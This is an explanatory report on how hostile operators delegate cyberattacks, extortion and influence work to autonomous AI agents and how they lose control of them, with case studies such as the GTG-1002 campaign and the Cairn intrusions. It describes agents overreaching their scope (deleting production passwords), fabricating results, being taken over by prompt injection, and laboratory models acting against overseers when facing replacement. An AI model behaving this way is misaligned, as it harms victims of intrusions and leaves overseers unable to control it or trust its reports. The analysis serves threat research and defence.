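# How adversaries might delegate tasks to autonomous AI agents, and how they can lose control of them

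## What does it mean to delegate a task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its operator is the person or group that deploys it and sets its task. Delegating a task means giving the agent a goal, the access to pursue it and the discretion to choose how. Programmers began delegating early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which the share of exchanges where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. Some operators with hostile aims have also delegated tasks to agents. Here, "adversary" means any such operator, whether a state service, contractor, criminal, terrorist group or influence campaign.

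### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A fairly simple program turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a request, such as to open a web page or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues built a small agent like this for hacking exercises on isolated test servers in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). It had sixteen tools, one of which only declared the job finished, and it made one request per turn until it used that tool or reached its limit of twenty turns.

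Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat-research group, puts the most weight on an agent's ability to check its result and try something else when an attempt fails. This ability makes up much of an agent's usefulness, but it also causes much of the trouble, because nobody specified the later attempts in advance. The same task can also run differently each time.

The record also serves as the agent's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long job older material has to be dropped or condensed into notes. For large jobs, operators often use a coordinating agent that splits the task, assigns the pieces to sub-agents and combines their reports. Each sub-agent has its own context window, and the coordinator sees little beyond their reports.

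It also matters whose computers run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the operator reaches it through an account. The provider can log every text that goes in or out and tie it to that account, but, as Chocron and colleagues stress, it sees neither the agent's tools nor its actions in the outside world. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, use and modify without restriction, in the wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). On the operator's own machines such a model leaves no provider in a position to watch, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* accordingly describes misuse of these models as harder to prevent and trace. (Some companies rent out open-weight models on their own computers. Then the host sees the traffic, just as with any hosted model.)

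Adversaries still use hosted models, and Chocron and colleagues give two reasons: the strongest models are hosted, and someone else does the engineering. Adversaries may lose little by going without them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* estimates that open-weight models catch up in only a few months.

### Neither a program nor an employee

Suppose a criminal group wants one firm's client list. The group could write a program to copy the list, which would do what its code specifies and stop if the list weren't in the expected place. It could hire a thief. Or it could order an AI agent to copy the list, touch nothing else, and stay unnoticed.

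*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from handing off a subroutine, because delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work. Mittal and colleagues add that delegating to an agent unavoidably transfers discretion too. Older automation carried out a fixed set of actions in a fixed order, whereas an agent gets a loose instruction in ordinary language and has to fill in whatever the instruction omits.

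A hired thief also fills in gaps in the instructions, but the crew can question the thief, hold back half the fee, or make threats. An agent will answer questions too, but its answers are just more text from the same model. It needs no fee and has no family or freedom to lose, so the crew alone bears the consequences if the job goes badly.

The crew's order leaves out many details. The client list could be the sales database, the invoicing spreadsheet or last year's backup, and the order doesn't specify whether a copy at the firm's accountant counts. The agent can't follow "touch nothing else" literally, because it has to open places that hold other things to find the list, and logging in usually creates a record somewhere. "Stay unnoticed" doesn't specify by whom or for how long, though an alarm tonight and an auditor's question next spring would be very different problems for the crew.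 The order also doesn't specify what the agent should do if its instructions conflict, or when it should give up.

It also omits the reason for the theft. A crew that plans to sell the list quietly may gain nothing if the firm discovers the theft. If the crew plans to extort the firm, the firm will learn of the theft anyway, so only the timing matters. Circumstances like these, which the agent may not know, make up the operational context. They determine what counts as success and how serious an error is.

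Making the agent more obedient would not solve this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) discusses a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end is explicit control, where the system follows orders literally. This is unsafe because literal readings produce absurd or harmful acts. Further along, the system applies common sense, then models what the person probably wants. At the far end, it acts on whatever it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Each step away from literalness makes the agent more sensible but harder to predict, so the crew has to some extent to choose between the two.

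### Four degrees of delegation

Operators can choose how much discretion to give an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult someone before each action has little autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. Four levels are enough to describe the theft crew's options.

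- **Advice.** The agent suggests and a person acts. A crew member sits at the keyboard while the agent proposes where the list might be.
- **Execution with approval points.** The agent acts, but at certain moments it must wait for a human decision, say before it copies anything.
- **Supervision after the fact.** The agent works through the job on its own and someone reads the log afterwards.
- **Unattended running.** The crew sets the goal and waits. Nobody follows the work.

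Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, which may be to drive the work, collaborate, consult, approve or only observe. Driving corresponds to advice. The three middle roles correspond to execution with approval points, with different amounts of user involvement. The observer can read activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch, so this role belongs to the last two degrees.

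Approval points are weaker than they look. A bored approver accepts requests without checking them, and the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. Supervision after the fact helps most where someone can still undo the damage. Tomašev and colleagues single out deleting databases and sending emails as irreversible, and tripping an alarm is irreversible too.

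Cisco Talos expects malicious operators to follow much the same path. In its account, agents first suggest actions to a human intruder, then take over routine tasks, and later work on a task from inside the victim's network and report back. In the last stage, a fully autonomous agent runs its own local model and contacts the operator only when the task is complete.

### The principal-agent problem

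Economists have studied delegation between people for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent (in economics, usually a person) who knows and does things the principal cannot see. Before the deal, the principal may not know how able or honest the agent is, a problem called hidden information or adverse selection. The principal may also be unable to see what the agent does afterwards, which is called hidden action or moral hazard.

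*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A good find brings the owner $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner shirks. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage, which in this model falls to zero, the miner shirks and the owner expects 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead pays a $100 bonus for a good find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by a third of that bonus. In the example, this is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, so the miner works hard even though the owner can't see it. The owner then expects 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

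The theft crew cannot motivate an AI agent with a bonus. The closest equivalent is the reward its developer used in training, and the crew had no say in that. The crew can only watch and test the agent, and both use up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

Researchers disagree over whether AI agents have aims of their own to hide. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably do not, though they note laboratory results that suggest otherwise. Rauba and colleagues rely on those results, including simulations in which models facing replacement acted against the people in charge. The answer matters less to the crew than one might expect. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) summarises the economic theory, in which divergent values are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, which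 comes from the way incentives and unequal information interact. If a loyal agent copies the wrong list and reports success, the crew is as badly informed as if the agent had deceived them.

There is also a lot the crew cannot see. Rauba and colleagues name three sources of this information imbalance in systems with several agents. First, each sub-agent's context window holds material that its coordinator never receives. Second, nobody can read a model's aims from its billions of parameters. Third, the reasoning behind an action often stays inside the model, and the explanation it gives is typically reconstructed afterward. When a coordinator manages the sub-agents, the imbalance exists both between the crew and the coordinator and between the coordinator and the sub-agents.

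Ordinary users face the same difficulty. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate how serious and how noticeable 23 kinds of failure would be, based on short scenarios. Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Still, participants rated both bypassed security controls and consequential actions without permission as serious and hard to notice.

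### Four ways it goes wrong

Departure from intent means that the agent pursues something other than what the operator meant. It might copy the list of a similarly named firm, or a folder of blank templates with the right title. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an everyday case in which Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later, improved version lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

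Exposure means that the agent's work reveals the operator or the plan, for example through a web search for the firm's name or through the logs of a hosted model. An unsanctioned action is one the operator did not authorise, whether or not it serves the task. Takeover means that someone else steers the agent, for example by prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction.

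Mittal and colleagues went through 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about AI agents and found 6,623 failures of 23 kinds. The agent ignored instructions in 13.0% of them, departed from an agreed plan in 11.5%, did work outside the task in 7.5%, and exposed information in 2.5%. These shares reflect what people choose to post about, and they did not correlate with what 73 survey participants had experienced. None of the 23 kinds covers an outsider taking over the agent.

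Chocron and colleagues classify more broadly, covering all harm that agents cause. They divide it by the operator's intent into accidents under benign operators and attacks by malicious ones, then sort the accidents by source and the attacks by target.

| Operator | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Agent-side failure | A customer-retention agent finds that guilt works and harasses people |
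| Benign | Operator-side failure | A misconfigured price monitor sends millions of queries an hour |
| Benign | Environment-side failure | An instruction on a web page redirects a browsing agent, which leaks data |
| Malicious | Systems | Intrusion, data theft |
| Malicious | Individuals | Romance scams, blackmail |
| Malicious | Collectives | Networks of fake personas, market manipulation |
| Malicious | Commons | Content pollution, benefits fraud |
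| Malicious | AI systems | Probing a hosted assistant for its hidden instructions |

This division makes sense for their purpose of tracing an agent to the account behind it, because only a malicious operator will try to avoid the trace. But it leaves out the accidents that malicious operators can also have. The theft crew's agent can misread its goal, run on a careless configuration or obey a planted instruction just as a shopkeeper's can, and then the crew is among those harmed.

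Of the four ways, unsanctioned action is the easiest to mistake for good work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of four products deleted the passwords. They also removed the rubbish, so the task was a success by the usual measure. Across paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, but overreached in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. Product design mattered even more, as three products with permissive settings overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for a product that asks before it continues.

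An agent can overreach by reading data as well as by taking actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both seem helpful. Similarly, the theft crew's agent might collect staff passwords because they make the client list easier to reach, which would serve the task but break the order.

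### Failure and loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which the operator can no longer direct, correct or stop an agent. It may last a minute or be permanent. It is different from failing a task. A crew whose agent copies the wrong list is still in control if it can call the agent off and send it back for the right one. But if the agent copies the right list and then carries on through the firm's network despite every command to stop, the crew has lost control even though the task succeeded.

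Other sources define loss of control in different ways, and one policy practitioner in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the concept "poorly defined to date". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. Its scale runs from deviation, which is fairly easy to contain, through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.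 Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), a proposed class of system that could run long cyber operations and sustain itself without human supervision, become relevant in the upper part of that scale.

The word "anyone's" makes the stricter definition a poor fit for adversaries. If a rival gang takes over the crew's agent, the crew has lost control of it, but the definition doesn't count this as loss of control because somebody still controls the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) handles this case better. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as relative to a particular party, so one party can lose control while another keeps it, even if the AI isn't superintelligent.

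They also break control down into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and any part can fail. A crew that leaves its agent unattended may have a working off-switch but not realize it needs to use it. By the narrower definition, the crew has not lost control, because it can still stop the agent. But until it notices the problem, an outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a loss of control.

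How likely agents are to resist control is a separate matter. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They covered models only up to mid-2025, which are well behind current ones. They also left out loss of control through delegation, where people hand decisions over to AI, as an adversary does by choosing to run an agent unattended.

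## Why would an adversary use agents instead of people?

Adversaries also have trouble controlling the people they give jobs to. Members of secret organisations steal funds, argue about targets and talk to the police, and the usual ways of preventing this leave evidence. Much of the appeal of AI agents is the hope of avoiding these problems.

### The terrorist's dilemma

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to the explosives expert Abu Khabab, listing six errors. One was that Abu Khabab had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and never given the accountant the voucher. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) cites the letter from an American military database of captured documents.

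The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* that leaders of covert groups need to control their members, but the messages and records this requires also help governments find them. In November 1986, French police discovered papers of the Basque separatist group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of damaging raids. ETA continued to keep papers, and when French police caught one of its top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

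Shapiro and Siegel explain this apparent carelessness partly by the role of luck in operations. In December 1999 US border agents stopped Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, because he was nervous and sweating heavily. He had caught malaria in Afghanistan, and without it he might have got through. A leader who hears only that an operation failed cannot tell whether the operative was idle or unlucky, so the leader needs a track record. Recruits are also scarce, and every new one is a security risk, so leaders need punishments milder than dismissal and have to keep track of who has earned them. Leaders often die or go to prison, so the group needs written records and can't rely on their memory alone.

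In their mathematical model, a leader with a small, fixed pool of operatives would like to use the best one every time, but an operative who is certain to be picked again has little reason to work hard. So the leader must sometimes use a worse one. The threat of being passed over works only if both sides know the history, which is a reason to keep records. That threat also helps explain why such groups keep mediocre people.

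Shapiro and Siegel also read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onward. They found significant conflicts between leaders and members in 57 of them, and monitoring that made the group less secure in 25. Mau Mau commanders in Kenya, for instance, had to give village leaders receipts for the food they took. The figure of 25 is probably low, since few memoirs discuss paperwork in detail.

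Using an AI agent changes the dilemma but doesn't remove it. A model learns nothing from being passed over for a job, so disciplining it serves no purpose. Unlike a terrorist leader with a recruit, the operator can also run the same job a hundred times on a test network and count the failures. This makes it fairly easy to tell bad luck from bad work, at least under conditions the test network reproduces. But an agent needs a running record to work, whereas a cautious cell of people could choose to write nothing down.

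### What states pay for deniability

States that work through outside hackers face a similar trade-off. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) is the main study of this. Maurer (2019) summarises the book's framework in *Cyberspace and International Relations* as a spectrum of control from delegation through orchestration to sanctioning, which here means tolerating.

American contractors are the model case of delegation. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020) describes how the US government screens the firms, requires their staff to be citizens with top-secret clearance, and forbids remote work. Under orchestration, a state gives money and support to a group that already shares its aims. Iran has done this since 2012 with students who had acted on their own, according to *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018). Sanctioning is common in the former Soviet Union, where authorities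 ignore hackers as long as their victims are abroad.

A capable state would most likely delegate for deniability. People normally delegate to a specialist, but Canfil (2016) points out in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that a state whose own services are the most skilled doesn't need one. Mannan adds that other states do lack talent, because hackers outside government often have more experience.

Weber notes that closer ties to a proxy make it harder for a state to deny responsibility. But a state with looser ties has less control over whether a conflict escalates and where its hacking tools end up. The proxy may take risks the state didn't want or even turn on it, which Maurer calls the "Frankenstein problem".

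North Korea tried to have both control and deniability. Mannan recounts a US criminal complaint alleging that Chosun Expo, a company that sold software and gambling products, was also a front for government hacking. A manager oversaw the employees, and a political attaché watched them. The complaint nonetheless tied the company to the state and to the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, in which the hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion and got $81 million. China has moved towards control. According to Weber's summary of the book, China tolerated its hackers until about 2003, orchestrated them for the next decade and has mainly delegated to them since 2013.

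An AI agent doesn't fit this spectrum well. A state can control an agent more tightly than any contractor, but it has nobody else to blame for what the agent does. A state can plausibly deny responsibility for a proxy's actions because the proxy might have acted for its own reasons. If the state claimed that its AI agent had exceeded its orders, it would be admitting that the agent was its own.

Agents might still help deniability indirectly. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) observes that individuals can run offensive automation with very little infrastructure. As that becomes common, a sophisticated intrusion will be weaker evidence that a state was behind it.

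### Cheaper labour

An adversary might use agents instead of people because it assumes that agents cost less, work faster and in parallel, require fewer accomplices who could defect or inform, and don't seek personal gain.

On cost, five levels of operational capacity (OC) give a rough measure of how much labour agents might replace. The research organisation RAND defined the levels in 2024 to help AI companies judge which thieves their security could stop, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them. Each level describes one operation, and its budget is an upper limit.

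| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | 10, experienced | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
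| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

If "several months" means six, an OC3 operation takes five person-years and an OC4 operation takes 100. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would take over 10,000 person-years and could cost $1 billion or more. These states also have to train people. RAND cites a US defence budget for 2020 with at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. A copy of a working agent needs no further training and can start at once.

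However, the levels differ in more than labour. OC3 includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who are dangerous because of their access. OC4 adds spies, physical operations, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. An adversary can't get any of these by running more agents, and they matter a great deal. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted on protecting AI companies' research secrets consistently named human intelligence as their top concern, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates.

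Agents should therefore be most useful to adversaries near the bottom of the scale. One person with good agents might be able to do as much work as an OC3 group, the lowest level that meets the proposed definition of a HACCA. A criminal gang with the same agents would still lack much of what makes an intelligence service an OC4 actor. States may also save less than the totals suggest. RAND points out that they reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than the full price.

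### Faster and in parallel

Dotterrer and colleagues write that intrusions by agents advance at the speed at which a model generates text, rather than at the pace of human direction. This applies only to the steps an agent does alone. If human decisions take up a tenth of an operation's time and agents do the rest twenty times as fast as people, the operation takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 of the original time, which makes it about seven times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than ten times as fast. Exceeding that limit requires removing approval points, so an operator who wants speed always has a reason to give up control.

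Using agents would not shorten delays that depend on the target's own pace. The Bangladesh Bank thieves watched the bank's network for months to learn how it worked, and a faster observer would still have had to wait for the bank to carry out its normal operations.

Principals sometimes hire several human agents and let them compete, which Maurer's book lists with screening and monitoring as a protection against rogue behaviour. Competition works poorly between copies of one model running in parallel, because they tend to share the same blind spots. For example, a hundred copies might all confuse the same two firms, which a hundred hired thieves would not all do.

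### Fewer accomplices, no greed

Secrecy gets harder as a group grows. If each accomplice had a 3% chance per year of being arrested or defecting, independent of the others, the chance of a group losing at least one member within the year would be about 6% for two people, 26% for ten and 95% for a hundred. Real risks aren't independent, since one arrest often leads to the next, but larger groups are still more likely to lose someone. If agents let two people do the work of ten, far fewer people could expose the operation.

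This may be the strongest of the four premises. An agent will not inform on its operator in return for a lighter sentence. However, whoever seizes the agent's records can read them, and if it runs on a hosted model, the provider may be watching too. Unlike human accomplices, the provider has no reason to keep quiet.

Human greed is a real problem for adversaries. In *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel argue that operatives are often short of money, even when their organisations seem to have plenty, because leaders pass funds through middlemen who skim some of the money and can't be watched closely for security reasons. Shapiro adds that finance and logistics are safer than fighting, so the people who do them tend to be less committed to the cause. Groups can also split over how to spend money, as the Movement of the 2nd of June, a small West German leftist group,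 did after robbing a series of banks in 1975.

An agent won't take a share of the money, but Shapiro and Siegel also looked in the memoirs for disputes over political goals, tactics and targets. Even without a motive, an agent can pick the wrong target or use a method its operator would have forbidden. A leader who suspects a middleman of stealing can at least count the cash, but an agent's report may look fine even when the agent has done something wrong.

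### Who gains most

Large state services already have staff and tools, so lower costs matter less to them than the ability to go after more targets, including ones that were never worth a team of specialists. They also have the most to lose from an operation that escalates, and their people may be slow to rely on agents. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber research institute, describe a "trust deficit" between operators and AI agents, which they say arises because the systems' decisions are opaque.

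Less capable states have more to gain from using agents. By Maurer's count, the number of states developing offensive cyber capabilities rose from about half a dozen to more than thirty in the decade to 2016, and some of them struggled to find skilled people. Agents could do work that such a state would otherwise give to criminals or students. The state would have more control over the work, but it could no longer blame them for it.

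A contractor's motive is simpler, since doing the same contract with fewer employees leaves more profit. The client is worse off. American screening rules cover people's citizenship, clearances and location, none of which has an obvious counterpart for a model. The state would also face most of the diplomatic consequences if the contractor lost control of an agent, so the contractor will probably accept more risk than the state would. Some contractors also have other customers. Chosun Expo, for example, sold ordinary programming services to private clients, and agents would make such side jobs easier to take on.

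By using agents, criminal groups get labour without having to recruit people or share the proceeds. A botched attempt on one victim often does them little harm, because they can try the next. Mistakes are riskier for a group that depends on a government's tolerance. If its agent broke into a company in that government's country by mistake, the group could lose the protection it needs to operate.

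Terrorist groups have the smallest pool of recruits, and each new recruit is a risk, so replacing even a few people with agents would help them. Agents would most likely replace people in the financial and administrative jobs where skimming occurs. Agents can't replace the people who carry out physical attacks, so leaders would still have to discipline those people and keep records on them.

In influence campaigns, almost all the work is writing, often under many names, and agents can do nearly all of it. Without agents, an adversary needs either paid staff, who know the personas are fake and can tell a journalist, or volunteers. Weber describes how quickly Russia could mobilise sympathetic hackers against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Volunteers like these believe in the cause, but they may not stop when the state wants them to. Agents can produce far more text on demand than people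 can, but all of it has to appear in public, where investigators can compare the fake personas.

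## What have adversaries delegated so far, and what have they kept?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, adversaries gave agents much of the work of breaking into computers and sorting through the contents, but mostly chose the victims and decided how to use the proceeds themselves. Supervision changed fastest. In 2025 people directed the agents or approved their main steps, but by the autumn of 2026 some criminals only set a goal and left the agents to pursue it.

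### An extortionist with 17 victims

Anthropic described the first widely discussed case in its *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025*. A criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped choose which data to copy, went through the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

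The criminal still directed the work. Looking back on the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the intrusions began from compromised remote-access connections and that humans remained "very much in the loop". Yet the criminal let the agent help make decisions one might expect a criminal to keep, such as how much ransom to demand.

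### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

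The group built a framework around Claude Code. A coordinating agent split each attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents, whose instructions did not reveal the wider purpose. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security software.

A person started each campaign by entering a target. The agents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what they found. They then needed a person's approval before they tried to break in, before they used stolen passwords to get further into a network, and before the group settled which data to take and keep. Between approvals they worked for hours. In one example from Anthropic, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human review took two to ten minutes. In another, they spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

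The approval points roughly match the steps that are hardest to undo. They also let people check the agents' claims, some of which were false. Unlike the extortionist, the group kept the final decision about what to take. This fits the idea that a state has more to lose from a mistake than a criminal does, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. After the intrusions, the group apparently handed its access to other teams to continue the work.

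### What "80–90%" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company says it based this figure on operational tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but its report contains no formula, and the percentage depends a lot on what one counts.

Measured by working time, the agents did more than 90% of the work in both of Anthropic's examples. In the first, the person worked for 2 of 62 minutes if both sides took their shortest time, and 10 of 250 if both took their longest, which is 3 to 4%. The same calculation gives 4 to 5% for the second. The agents' share is lower if one counts the steps Anthropic lists. They did 14 of 16 steps (88%) in the first example and 9 of 11 (82%) in the second. Both figures fall within the published range, but this may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't mention counting steps. If one counts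 only decisions at approval points, the agents' share is zero.

"Tactical work" also excludes choosing the victims and whatever the other teams did with the access. Anthropic separately puts human involvement at 10 to 20% of "total effort", but it could see only what passed through its own model. It would not have seen the months someone may have spent building the framework, or an analyst reading stolen files on another computer. The human share of the whole operation was therefore probably larger than 10 to 20%, but nobody outside the group can say by how much.

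The percentage of the work an agent does also doesn't measure how much it contributes to the operation's success, because even its useless actions raise that percentage.

*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, a November 2025 *Ars Technica* article by Dan Goodin, reports several doubts beyond the 90% figure. Outside researchers found it odd that attackers would get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. They also noted that few intrusions succeeded and that hackers had automated attacks with similar tools for years. Anthropic made matters worse by first stating in its public summary that the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The company soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

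Critics are right that the report lacks detail. It names no victims, lists no technical traces that defenders could look for in their own logs, and doesn't explain how Anthropic connected the group to China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model and the report recommends using AI for defence. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model probably wouldn't disclose that the model made up results and that most of the intrusions failed. Later cases, which other investigators found by other means, make it easier to believe that agents could do this kind of work in 2025, but they don't confirm the percentage or the attribution.

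### Criminals stop supervising

Google's public statements suggest that adversaries' use of AI changed quickly in 2026. In April, Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet common (Mitchell, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, 2026). In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), the company's team for tracking hackers, described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by adversaries.

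In September the team published a case from the second quarter of the year. A criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written playbooks into a system for finding weaknesses and collecting credentials. Building and launching it took less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. The agents then managed the scans and handled errors without continuous human input, and obtained thousands of third-party credentials. The human supplied the goal and the playbooks, and the agents did most of the remaining work. Google's analysts were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined existing techniques.

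John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If he is right, the first thing they stop doing will probably be requiring a human to approve the agent's actions.

The one-person campaign that autumn shows how little supervision some criminals now think they need. It ran on Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. The user enters a starting point and a goal. The agents record each fact they discover on a shared board, decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. The user can post hints on the board but doesn't have to.

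*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels that were open to anyone on the internet and probably belonged to criminals. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, appeared to belong together, and their instructions were in Chinese. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters investigation, followed this operator's campaign from 25 September to mid-October. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and got into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The operator's instructions on how to attack were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

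Fagerland estimated that the models' output had cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. That is about $4 for each site attacked, so the attacker could afford a failure rate above 90%. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, so the successes alone took some 2,300 agent-hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to work that long, though a skilled hacker might need fewer than 23 hours per site. On RAND's scale, the spending falls between the limits for a hobbyist and a lone professional, but few lone professionals could attack 1,200 sites in three weeks.

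The $5,000 covers only the models, not servers or the operator's time. Reuters describes "one hacker", whereas Fagerland writes of an activity cluster and a group, and the open panels can't show how many people were involved. Some of the intrusions were shallow. The appliance maker SharkNinja told Satter that the attack reached only a standalone site with product support information, and Deere saw no sign that the intruders had reached sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took.

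Satter reports that the Israeli security firm Gambit found other criminals working in similar ways. It found Russian-speaking extortionists using the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations, and then a campaign that used AI agents to breach 25 companies and take at least 600,000 credit card records. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, interviewed in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), attributes the growth in autonomous attacks mainly to better models, which have become much stronger at analysing code and using other software.

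### CyberStrikeAI and two older ways of working

Even criminals who use AI heavily do not usually delegate everything to it yet. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises what the security company TrendAI found on three servers left exposed by attackers with targets in Japan.

One operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security-testing program, to divide an attack among 44 agents. Their tasks ranged from searching for weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports, and they also produced fake login pages in Japanese. Within a short period in October 2026, the system tested at least 19 identifiable organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. It filed a report on each in the same format, together with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform ran the process, since a person's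 notes would vary more. The evidence shows little more than testing, because a report on an organisation doesn't prove that anyone got into it.

On the next server, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool writing. That campaign lasted 24 days in August and September, and in one intrusion the attacker took land registry and commercial records, Windows credentials and email. The third operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns with them between January and October. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operators were connected.

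Only the human-led attack led to a documented theft, while the highly automated platform produced mainly reports. This is weak evidence, because the automated operation had only just begun. Still, agents may so far have increased the number of attempts more than their quality. TrendAI's researchers similarly think that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

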